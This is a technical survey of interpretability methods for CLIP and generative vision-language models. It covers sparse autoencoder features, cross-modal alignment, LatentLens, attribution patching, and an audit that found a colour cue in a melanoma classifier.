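Suppose a feature activates at 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of strawberries and at 0.1 on a photograph of a bus. The strawberry photographs have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the bus photograph. The three pairs then have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, and the score is 0.75. If the feature also activated at 1 on the bus photograph, the score would fall to 0.35.

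Pach and colleagues applied the score to the neurons of a large CLIP model and to SAEs trained on its class token, with about 20 features active per image. They took the similarities from DINOv2, an image model trained without text. Neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.0135, while the features of an SAE four times as wide as the layer averaged 0.19. The best neuron scored about 0.01, and the best feature scored 0.78.

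The size of this gain depends heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. With a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the same neurons average 0.48 and the same features 0.61, an improvement of about a quarter, compared with fourteenfold under DINOv2. Sparse features score higher with both encoders, but it would be a mistake to quote either ratio as the amount by which SAEs improve interpretability.

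The neurons' scores barely vary, probably because most neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image, which pulls each score towards the average similarity between any two images. The score is therefore a poor test of whether a neuron's *strongest* activations have a clear theme, and the work on RN50x4 found that many do. The score does show that the images activating a typical sparse feature are much more alike than random images.

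To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the score agreed with the majority about four times in five. Agreement was only 56%, close to chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose to 81% for differences between 0.3 and 0.4 and 94% for differences between 0.6 and 0.7. The score therefore separates clear features from muddled ones well but ranks features of similar quality poorly. The annotators also saw only the strongest activations, and a sample of that kind would have misled an auditor about CLIP's East Africa neuron.

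Even when the SAE had exactly as many features as the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original neurons, so extra width does not fully explain the improvement. Allowing fewer active features raised the scores further but reduced how much of the variance in the activations the SAE explained, from 74.9% with 50 active features per image to 31.3% with one. An auditor who chose an SAE by its scores alone could end up with one that leaves most of this variance unexplained. The perfect scores in the widest SAEs are also somewhat suspect, because a feature that fires on just two nearly identical pictures would get a perfect score.

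Pach and colleagues also used such features to steer LLaVA's answers.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after nested Russian dolls, had the highest average scores in this comparison. It puts its features in a fixed order and trains the first small group to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full set. The earliest features belong to every group, so training pushes them towards broad concepts and leaves the details to later ones. At equal width, explained variance was 2 or 3 points lower in most of the comparisons, which shows that two measures of SAE quality can rank SAEs differently.

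Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of species to see whether the order of its feature groups matches a human hierarchy. They set the group sizes to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each feature, they took the 16 strongest images and measured how far down the taxonomic tree the pictured species still shared a branch. The average depths for the five groups, in order, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later features are somewhat more specific, but the differences are small and the first group is more specific than the second, so the match with biological taxonomy is loose.

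Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same name for a different kind of nesting. They keep one set of features and rebuild each activation several times, first from its few largest feature activations and then from more and more of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ largest feature activations, $k_i$ doubles from one term to the next, and the weights $\alpha_i$ determine how much each reconstruction counts. After training, the researchers drop the limit on active features and use every feature with a positive activation. This method avoids both the shrinkage caused by the usual penalty and the fixed $k$ of a top-k SAE.

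On ImageNet, the version that puts more weight on small $k$ reconstructs very accurately, leaving 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for a top-k SAE with $k = 64$. However, the result is not very sparse. About 83% of the 6,144 features are zero for a typical image, which leaves roughly 1,050 active, more than the 768 numbers in the vector they represent. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak activations to reconstruction and don't treat them as meaningful, so an auditor would have to concentrate on the strong ones.

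They named the features by comparing each feature's direction with CLIP's text vectors for a list of words and then validating the matches. This gave them more than 120 concepts, including smiles, groups of three, lights in darkness, Ireland and Germany. The "smile" feature responded most strongly to captions about smiling and pictures of smiling faces.

These names cover only about 2% of the features. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not correspond to simple concepts in their vocabulary. Word lists also limited SpLiCE and TextSpan, but here the list affects only the labels. Unnamed features remain in the SAE, and an auditor can still look at the images that activate them.

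### Gender and faces

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the named features to look for bias in a model built on CLIP. They trained a single-layer classifier to predict gender from CLIP's vectors for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The classifier was nearly perfect, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.99. Using a statistical analysis of the feature activations, they found that "bearded" was associated with male predictions, "blonde" with female predictions and "glasses" weakly with male ones.

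The researchers then raised each feature on a photograph of a woman, turned the edited features back into a CLIP vector and ran the classifier again. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female. Each effect levelled off as the feature grew stronger. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the classifier responds to the edited direction.

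The published demonstration uses only single example photographs. A very large increase may produce a vector that no real photograph would have, so the point where the effect levels off may not reflect how biased the classifier is in practice. A beard is also real evidence about a person's gender, while glasses are close to a spurious cue, and an auditor cannot tell which is which from the SAE alone.

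Other work suggests that a few named features will not capture everything a model associates with gender. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) decomposed patch vectors instead of one vector per image and concluded that no single concept direction could represent gender on CelebA, where the information was spread over several parts of the face. One of the features it linked to bias concentrated on the eyes, plausibly because eye make-up correlates with gender in the dataset. Another showed only dark hair. Using this feature to remove bias indicated that it was relevant, but exactly what it encoded remained unclear.

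The same method gave much tidier results on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background. It found one feature for dense vegetation and another for open water. SAEs and similar methods may therefore be better at exposing biases tied to one part of an image than those spread across many. Removing one gender-related feature from a face model could leave most of the gender information in place.

### Do images and words use the same features?

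Naming an image feature by comparing its direction with word vectors assumes that images and text share directions. One reason to doubt this is the *modality gap*, the separation between CLIP's image and text vectors that SpLiCE has to correct for. Because of this gap, a photograph of a dog may be closer to a photograph of a lorry than to the caption "a dog".

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on image and text vectors from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature they computed a *modality score*, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on text:

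$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_{\text{image}} + \bar{z}_{\text{text}}}$$

A score near 1 means only images activate the feature, a score near 0 means only text does, and 0.5 means both do equally. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but when the researchers weighted each feature by its average activation, nearly all of the weight belonged to features that respond to one modality.

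This is puzzling, because these models match pictures with captions very well. The explanation is that two features can respond to different modalities and still point in similar directions. Leaving out offsets and reconstruction errors, an image vector is a sum of terms $z_i d_i$, where $z_i$ is a feature's activation and $d_i$ its direction, and the caption's vector is a sum of terms $z'_j d_j$. Their dot product, which determines the match, is then

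$$u \cdot t \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

An image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing together raise the similarity score between an image and its caption if they point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues average each feature pair's contribution to this score over matching images and captions, and call the result the pair's *bridge score*. The bridge score is high when the two features are active on the same image-caption pairs and have similar directions. The links are often many-to-many; for example, one visual feature for surfboards connects to a cluster of textual descriptions.

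The researchers also tested how well each feature's direction separates images from text. A direction unrelated to modality should do no better than chance. Many directions came close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, including those of features that activate on only one modality. A feature can therefore represent something that images and text share but activate on only one of them.

The SAE's selection step can produce this mismatch. Suppose an SAE keeps only the two strongest features, and a surfing feature reaches 0.5 on both a photograph and its caption. The feature stays on the photograph, where the other candidates reach 0.6 and 0.4, but disappears on the caption, where they reach 0.7 and 0.6. An auditor would label it an image feature even though its direction was equally strong in both. Before concluding that a model ignores a concept in text, auditors should therefore check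 the feature's value before selection or project the text vectors onto its direction.

### Which features come back after retraining

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so a second training run may find different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors. For every two SAEs, they matched the features so that their directions agreed as closely as possible, then averaged the similarity of the matched features. The result was 0.16, where 1 would mean the two SAEs had identical feature directions.

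The 512 features with the highest average activation were far more stable, with a similarity of 0.92. They accounted for about 99% of the total activation, so the instability is mostly among features that are rarely active. The strongest features also stayed fairly constant when the training mix changed from five images per text to five texts per image, though a larger share of images or text produced more features for that modality.

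The finding is more reassuring for someone who wants a general description of the model than for auditors, who are often looking for something rare. Several of the unstable features had clear meanings, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. A feature for a watermark or a piece of hospital equipment could easily be unstable too, appearing in one SAE but not the next. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, too, some bias-related features appeared consistently across random seeds and others in only a fraction of them. On Waterbirds, the unreliable ones were autumn foliage and the boundary between land and water.

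Training several SAEs and examining the features from all of them would lower the risk of missing such a cue. Training on images from the domain under audit might also help, because a concept that is rare in general photographs may be common there. Neither step guarantees that an SAE will learn a separate feature for the cue.

### The Iso-Energy assumption

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe what ordinary SAEs find, but many different dictionaries can rebuild the same vectors about equally well. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that something besides reconstruction and sparsity has to guide the choice. They propose the *Iso-Energy assumption*, under which a concept that images and text truly share has the same average energy in both. The energy of a feature is its average squared activation, so for a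 shared feature $k$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

Equal energy is a reasonable requirement for a shared concept, but it is not enough to identify one. A feature that fired on pictures of dogs and on captions about cats could meet it. The training method is stricter than the assumption, because it compares each image with its own caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues add a term to the usual loss,

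$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b} \sum_{n=1}^{b} z_n \cdot z'_n$$

where $z_n$ and $z'_n$ are the feature activations for image $n$ and its caption, rescaled to length one, and $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The term lowers the loss when the same features are active on both. Its weight $\beta$ is only about 0.0001, so reconstruction still dominates.

An SAE trained to find shared features might produce them where none exist, so the researchers tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. When the features were identical in both modalities, the aligned SAE matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary SAE, but it still recovered only about half of the pattern. When each feature differed between modalities, both SAEs reached about 0.82, so in these tests the extra term did not reduce accuracy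 when its assumption of identical features was false.

In six real models from the CLIP and SigLIP families, most features of the aligned SAEs responded to both images and text, in sharp contrast to the earlier results. A few very strong features responded to only one modality and behaved like constant offsets that mark a vector as an image or a text. Removing the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap, whereas an older method that shifts the average image and text vectors to the same point left the two groups clearly apart.

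Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the ratio of alignment due to shared features to alignment due to single-modality features, to find out which features connect images with text. In the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the ratio rose from 0.33 with an ordinary SAE to 4.23 with an aligned one. The paper reports that the ratio grew by more than a factor of ten across models, but its results show this only for ViT-B/32. In the other five models, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. For SigLIP2 it reached only 1.48, which would leave about 40% of the alignment to single-modality features. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that shared features account for all of the alignment.

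The ablation results support the claim better. Removing the aligned SAE's single-modality features hardly changed how well five of the six models retrieved matching images and captions. The exception was again ViT-B/32, where recall changed by 0.125, less than the 0.224 for the ordinary SAE. All these tests use the SAE's reconstructions, so they don't measure the effect of whatever the SAE left out.

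The researchers also tried editing images with words. They added the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the vector for a picture of a ruby and searched for a sapphire. The full text vector also contains features that belong only to text, so adding it produces a vector unlike that of any real image. Adding only the shared features kept the result closer to real image vectors in all six models, and retrieval on a fashion benchmark was no worse.

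It is debatable how much the two accounts conflict. Papadimitriou and colleagues had already found that many single-modality features point in directions that have little to do with modality, as one would expect if an ordinary SAE splits a shared concept into image and text versions. The aligned SAE merges these versions because its training rewards merging, so its larger count of shared features is partly a result of the method. The ablation test is stronger evidence that the merged features are useful.

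The number of shared features is therefore a poor description of a model, because different SAEs can give different numbers for the same model. An aligned SAE is probably better for following a concept from text to images, since with an ordinary one the auditor may have to find the text and image versions separately. An ordinary SAE may be safer when the suspected problem exists only in images, such as a scanner artefact. All six models produce one vector per image and one per text, and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative models.

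### Training SAEs inside a generative model

In a generative VLM, image patches and words pass through the same layers of the language model, so a single SAE can learn from both. Liao, Yang and Wei did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). Features were much less clear on images than on text. At layer 15, an ordinary SAE had a monosemanticity score of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. For example, one feature associated with a park bench was also active on the grass around it.

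An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, although neighbouring patches often belong to one object. Liao and colleagues therefore divide each image into regions, grouping patches that are close together and attend strongly to one another in the language model. They train the SAE with two added penalties, one that discourages a feature from being active in several regions and another that encourages patches in the same region to use the same features.

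For each region, the first penalty takes the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activations. It then adds these values over all regions and squares the total. If a feature has an activation of 1 on four patches in one region, the region's value is 2 and the penalty is 4. If the four patches are in four different regions, each region's value is 1 and the penalty is 16.

At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance and used about 61 fewer features on average across layers. The researchers measured overlap against regions produced by the same grouping method they used in training, so an improvement on outlines drawn by people would be more convincing.

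Both penalties apply only to image patches, but the features also became clearer on text, and the share of features whose image and text meanings agreed rose by 4.3% at layer 5. A language model judged this agreement from descriptions that other models had generated, so mistakes in those descriptions could affect the result. The gains are modest, and the structured SAE seems mainly to help an auditor see where in the picture a feature applies. The aligned SAE makes a more basic change because it affects which features count as shared.

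### Reading visual tokens with LatentLens

An auditor can also try to read a generative model's visual tokens without training an SAE. The best-known tool is the *logit lens*, which applies the language model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers. This matrix normally turns the final activation into a score for every item in the vocabulary. If "dog" scores high for an image patch's vector, the auditor takes the word as a description of the patch. A similar method compares the vector with the model's input vector for each vocabulary item.

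Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, see two weaknesses in these methods. The methods can return only vocabulary items, many of which are word fragments. They also compare activations from every layer with the same fixed vectors, though a middle layer may represent things quite differently from the input or the output. The logit lens tends to work best near the output, where activations have become predictions of the next word.

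LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions through the language model alone and stored the vector of every token at eight layers. To interpret a visual token, they find the stored vectors, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity to it and return the words and captions those vectors came from. One image patch of a building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The caption makes clear that "stories" means floors, whereas the logit lens could have returned only the word.

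They tested 15 VLMs. They built nine of these by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders and training only the connector between them. OpenAI's GPT-5 was given the image with the area around the patch marked, and judged whether any of the top five words described something there, something conceptually related or something elsewhere in the image. On average across models and layers, GPT-5 accepted the descriptions of 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the comparison to input vectors and 24% with the logit lens.

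Much of the advantage appears to come from comparing visual tokens with the right layers. Visual tokens at the input and in the early layers were most similar to text vectors from the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16. The connector seems to place image patches directly among vectors that already represent the meaning of words in context. Comparing visual tokens with input vectors or using the logit lens would not reveal this. This suggests that a low logit lens score is weak evidence that a visual token has no readable content.

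One of the encoders, DINOv2, was never trained on text. Most visual tokens were readable even in the models that used it, so the match with language cannot depend entirely on an encoder like CLIP that learned from captions. But Krojer and colleagues found that these models wrote worse captions, which averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the models that used CLIP and SigLIP.

The 68% reflects a judging rule under which one acceptable word out of five was enough, even if it referred to something elsewhere in the picture. The same rule applied to all three methods, but LatentLens may have had a better chance of naming something in the picture by luck, because its stored captions describe visible scenes, while a vocabulary includes many word fragments and words for things that can't be seen. The judge agreed reasonably well with human annotators on 1,020 cases (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68,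 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't remove the possible advantage.

LatentLens also shares the weakness of fixed word lists, because it cannot identify something that no stored caption mentions. An auditor who knows the relevant field can add captions from it with little computation. Processing all 2.99 million captions took about two hours of GPU time, and using only 1% of them gave comparable results.

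## Ranking features by their contribution to a prediction

Attribution estimates how much each sparse feature contributed to a particular output, which helps an auditor decide which of thousands of features to examine. Even a clear label describes only what a feature responds to, and the model may make little use of that feature. For example, a skin-lesion model could have a feature for ruler marks that is active on many photographs but has almost no effect on the diagnosis.

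In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features from two Gemma 2 language models two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's direction matches the words that activate it, and the output score measures how much raising the feature promotes the words its direction points to. Few features scored high on both. One feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers raised it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary".

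Labels for CLIP features can also hide differences in what the features do. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) notes that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim shifted the crop of an image by one patch and measured whether each feature stayed active on the same content. Features that did, which they take to be local, affected CLIP's predictions and confidence differently from those that did not. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patch where a feature is most active is often not what causes it to activate. For example, a "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

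### Labels, the logit lens and gradients

Dreyer and colleagues combine labels with attribution. They trained the class-token SAEs described earlier on the output of the last transformer block, for four sizes of CLIP. To label feature $j$, they collect the images that activate it most and average the vectors that a separate model, MobileCLIP-S2, gives these images. With $m_j$ for this average, the score of a candidate label with text vector $t$ is

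$$s_j(t) = \cos(m_j, t) - \cos(m_j, t_{\text{empty}})$$

where $t_{\text{empty}}$ is the vector of an empty prompt. The candidates are the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the feature receives the name with the highest score.

This label describes only what activates the feature. The logit lens is one way to estimate the feature's effect on the output. For a CLIP feature, this means passing its direction $v_j$ through the model's final rescaling and projection, as though no other feature were active, and taking the cosine between the resulting vector and a caption's vector. This cosine is the same for every image, so it cannot show how much the feature contributed to a particular score.

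The exact contribution is the difference between CLIP's score $y$ for the image and the score after ablating the feature. Dreyer and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the feature's activation $z_j$ by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{z_j = 0} \;\approx\; z_j\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

This is a form of *attribution patching*, a method from work on language models. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all features, so the method is faster than exact ablation, which needs a separate calculation for each feature.

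For an image vector $x$, and leaving out CLIP's final rescaling step, LayerNorm, the approximation works out as

$$z_j\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = z_j\, \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|x\|}\,\Big(\cos(v_j, t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the logit lens score. The second term lowers the attribution when the feature points the same way as an image vector that already matches the caption. The factor outside the brackets accounts for how strongly the feature is active. LayerNorm adds another scaling factor, and the formula then holds if LayerNorm's learned offset is small.

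### A worked attribution

These measures can disagree, as the earlier picture of a dog on a leash shows. The picture's vector is $x = 2v_1 + 1v_2 = (2.6,\ 0.8)$, with $v_1 = (1, 0)$ for the dog and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for the leash. Suppose the caption's vector is $t = (0.8, 0.6)$, which has length one. The cosine between $x$ and $t$ is then 0.94.

| Measure | Dog ($v_1$) | Leash ($v_2$) |
|---|---|---|
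| Activation | 2 | 1 |
| Logit lens | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Activation × logit lens | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Activation × gradient | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Exact contribution | −0.02 | +0.14 |

Removing the dog leaves only the leash direction, whose cosine with the caption is 0.96, so the score *rises* by 0.02. Removing the leash leaves only the dog direction and lowers the score by 0.14, to 0.80. The logit lens ranks the leash first but gives the dog a high score too, and multiplying by the activation puts the dog first. Only activation times gradient gets both signs right. For the dog, it gives

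$$\frac{2}{2.72}\,\big(0.80 - 0.941 \times 0.956\big) \approx -0.07$$

The attribution sizes are only approximate, because the gradient is the slope at the current activation and the score does not change linearly. If the dog's activation rose from 0 to 2, the score would climb from 0.96 to its maximum of 1 at an activation of about 0.47, then fall to 0.94. The gradient at 2 reflects only the fall. The negative attribution therefore means that this picture has more of the dog direction than the best match would, not that dogs count against the caption.

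The two attributions add up to zero because doubling every activation makes the image vector longer without changing its angle to the caption vector. The same is approximately true of CLIP if one includes the SAE's offset and reconstruction error as extra features. An auditor can use the attributions to rank features, but not to divide a CLIP score into shares.

### Deletion and insertion tests

To test the ranking, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and used each image's class name as its caption. In the deletion test, they set the ten most relevant features to zero one after another and measured how quickly the score fell. In the insertion test, they started with every feature at zero and restored the most relevant ones first. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly under deletion and recover quickly under insertion.

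The paper compares activation times gradient with four other rankings: the logit lens, activation times logit lens, activation alone and a random order. It also tests *integrated gradients*, which combines gradients from several points between zero and the current activation. In the main text, activation times gradient did best on both the deletion and insertion tests. The results in the appendix, which covers more models, are less clear-cut. Activation times logit lens did about as well on deletion, though it often did worse on insertion. Integrated gradients generally did best when many features were deleted, but with ten steps it takes about ten times as much computation.

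Activation alone was a poor guide to a feature's contribution. In the two largest models, the first step of the tests suggested that a very active feature may contribute nothing to the score or even lower it. This is the study's most direct evidence that a feature can be strongly active without supporting the prediction.

The quality of the ranking also depends on the choice of images. When the researchers averaged attributions over images of the right class, the ranking worked for that class as a whole. Every method that relied on the images did much worse when they used 500 random images instead, and the plain logit lens performed best. Average attributions may therefore be of little use to auditors who don't yet know which images matter.

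These tests check whether the attributions predict the effects of ablation. A feature could still rank correctly and have a misleading label, because the tests do not check labels.

### Searching for unexpected features

Dreyer and colleagues use labels and attributions together to search for surprises in two ways. One is to look for features with high relevance and low semantic alignment, meaning that they contribute a lot to a prediction but match none of the expected labels well:

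$$R_j \geq \tau_{\text{rel}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_j(t) \leq \tau_{\text{align}}$$

The auditor sets both thresholds. With this method, the auditor is more likely than with SpLiCE to notice that a concept is missing from the word list, because a poor match is one reason to inspect a feature.

In their own search of ViT-L/14, the researchers selected features by high average activation instead of relevance, so the result would not depend on one caption. They found features for clip art, video-game graphics, US states, watermarks, image captions, car logos and the character "O" or "0". Given what the deletion tests showed about activation, these features are worth testing, but finding them this way is not yet evidence that CLIP relies on them.

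Many features were also hard to interpret. For most of the 17,455 features active on at least 20 images, the images that activated them most strongly did not look much alike. Features with higher peak activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). This helps auditors because the most influential features are often among the easier ones to interpret. The SAE still gave a much richer description than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary. The SAE produced 5,363 distinct labels, while principal component analysis produced fewer than 500.

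The other search looks for features that contribute much more than expected. For each class, the researchers compute every feature's relevance on about 200 images of that class and record the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They then take images from *other* classes that nevertheless score highly for the class name, and flag a feature if

$$\frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Machinery features contribute little to the "crane" score of a typical photograph of the bird. If a photograph of a building site also scores highly for "crane", those features may contribute far more than expected, and the search flags them.

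The threshold of three standard deviations is less precise than it sounds. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 740 would be that far above the mean, but a sparse feature's relevance is far from normally distributed because the feature is zero on most images. If a feature is almost never active on photographs of cranes, its standard deviation is close to zero and even a small contribution can pass the threshold. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a large enough sample would also justify the rule, by the central limit theorem. This is doubtful, because the theorem concerns averages and the rule is applied to single images. The rule is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, and the researchers also required each flagged feature to be active at least ten times.

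They ran this search on ViT-B/16 with a fifth of ImageNet's training images, then reviewed the flagged features by hand. They report 232 failure cases in four groups:

- 76 involved polysemous words, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image can presumably score well by matching only part of the name.
- 21 involved typography, the weakness that Goh and colleagues had traced to CLIP's multimodal neurons.
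- 57 involved spurious correlations.

The search did not need a list of suspected failures, but people still had to look at the images, decide what each feature represented and judge whether the model's use of it was a mistake. It is unclear how many of the 57 spurious correlations were new, because the benchmark built from these cases includes 50 ImageNet artefacts that Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those 50 are among the 57.

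### Text prompts and linear classifiers

The researchers used these cases to compare CLIP's usual method, which matches images with class names, against linear classifiers trained on its image vectors. They mainly measured the probability that a real image of the class scores higher than a misleading one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching with class names was more robust to spurious correlations, while linear classifiers did better on ambiguous names and typography.

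The researchers' choice of images probably explains part of this result. They searched for images that text prompts misclassified, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage. The known artefacts came from ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet images can learn that dataset's accidental patterns. Another plausible reason for the difference is that a linear classifier learns "crane" from labelled pictures and never has to interpret the word. But the benchmark can't show how often either kind of classifier fails on ordinary images.

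Larger CLIP models also did better. But the search had selected images that fooled ViT-B/16, so other models may look somewhat better than they would on images chosen to fool them.

Better prompts helped with some failures. Using the full class description instead of a short name raised the main measure by 0.135 for polysemous words and 0.060 for compound nouns. For typography, combining the full description with templates such as "an image of a..." raised the measure by 0.117. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short word written in the image matters less when the prompt is longer. None of these changes measurably affected spurious correlations, where the combined effect was −0.005 with a standard error of 0.012. This makes sense, because a clearer prompt can resolve an ambiguous name but doesn't separate an object from the things that usually appear beside it.

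### The melanoma classifier

The study's most complete audit is of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's image vectors to separate melanoma from other lesions, using 3,629 and 4,000 images respectively from the ISIC 2019 dataset. They also trained an SAE on a larger collection of ISIC images and computed which features contributed most to the classifier's output.

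Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink colouring, which the researchers interpreted as a background artefact. These features had mean relevances of 4.9% and 2.8% and pushed the classifier towards "non-melanoma". To test this, the researchers edited the photographs, doubling the red channel and capping it at its maximum value. Accuracy on melanoma images fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The added red made the classifier favour "non-melanoma" whatever the lesion was, which in practice would mean missing more cancers.

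The edit is good evidence, independent of the SAE and the attributions, that colour affects the classifier. It is weaker evidence that the background is responsible, because it also changes the lesion's colour. Doubling the red channel may also produce photographs unlike any a clinic would take. Some melanomas are red or pink, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide when the classifier should use this cue.

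The researchers then trained a new classifier that was less sensitive to red. They took non-melanoma images on which one of the colour features was strongly active, averaged their vectors, and subtracted the average for images on which it was weakly active. This gave a direction for redness, $r$. During training, they shifted each image vector $u$ by a random amount along it,

$$u' = u + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\, r$$

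with $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The label stayed the same whichever way the vector moved, so redness became a less useful cue.

Adding red to the photographs now lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, with standard errors of about 2 points. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the classifier even more stable. Both colour features became less relevant, and one now counted as evidence *for* melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues note that this would be medically valid if the feature responded to the lesion's own colour, but the experiment did not establish that it did.

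In this audit, attribution suggested a cue, an ordinary image edit confirmed that the model relied on it, and the SAE feature helped to correct that reliance. The study did not compare this method with a black-box search. Colour is a fairly obvious thing to vary in photographs of skin, so a careful tester might have found the same problem without internal access.

### Attribution at earlier layers

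In all of these experiments, Dreyer and colleagues examined the class token after the last transformer block. They acknowledge that they may have missed important processing in earlier layers, although their method can be applied there. They also did not attribute predictions to features of individual patches, which an audit of a generative VLM would usually need.

An auditor hardly needs the approximation at the last layer. The only remaining steps are a rescaling, a matrix multiplication and a cosine, and at most 64 features are active per image, so computing each contribution exactly takes little compute. Approximation saves much more compute at earlier layers, where each exact ablation requires running the rest of the network again, but it is also likely to be less accurate there.

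Tests on language models give some idea of the errors to expect from attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the method with exact interventions on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th because it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause of error. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the total look negligible.

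Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that shows when to distrust an estimate. The score is the size of the next term in the approximation, which measures how much the output curves, divided by the size of the original estimate. In one test, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. In the dog-and-leash example, the scores are about 0.4 for the dog and 0.6 for the leash, so both estimates would be flagged.

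Adding the next term often improves the estimate, but not always. It moves the leash's estimate from 0.07 to 0.12, closer to the true 0.14, but moves the dog's from −0.07 to −0.10, further from the true −0.02. Zhang and Wang saw the same problem on one task, where the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

For earlier layers, the safest way to use attribution is to shortlist features and then ablate them. The shortlist should extend well beyond the top few, because an important feature can rank low. Attribution graphs, which follow contributions from one layer to the next, also need to be checked by ablation.

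## Switching features off and tracing their effects

To test an attribution, an auditor has to change the feature. Researchers have done this in CLIP's image encoder, in generative VLMs that use such encoders, and in the language models that generate the answers. Some effects hold across whole datasets, while others have been shown on only one image.

### Steering features in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model. They first measured how many features change CLIP's output in a predictable way. For each feature $f$, they set its activation to a high value on every patch of an image $i$ and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before ($P_i$) and after ($\tilde{P}_i$). Written with the sum over words $v$ that their explanation implies,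 the feature's *steerability* over a set of images $I$ is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

The score is close to 1 if steering moves nearly all the probability to one new word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten new words. The researchers set the threshold at 0.1. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested passed it. About 100 were almost perfectly steerable, including one that moved nearly all the probability to "dragon".

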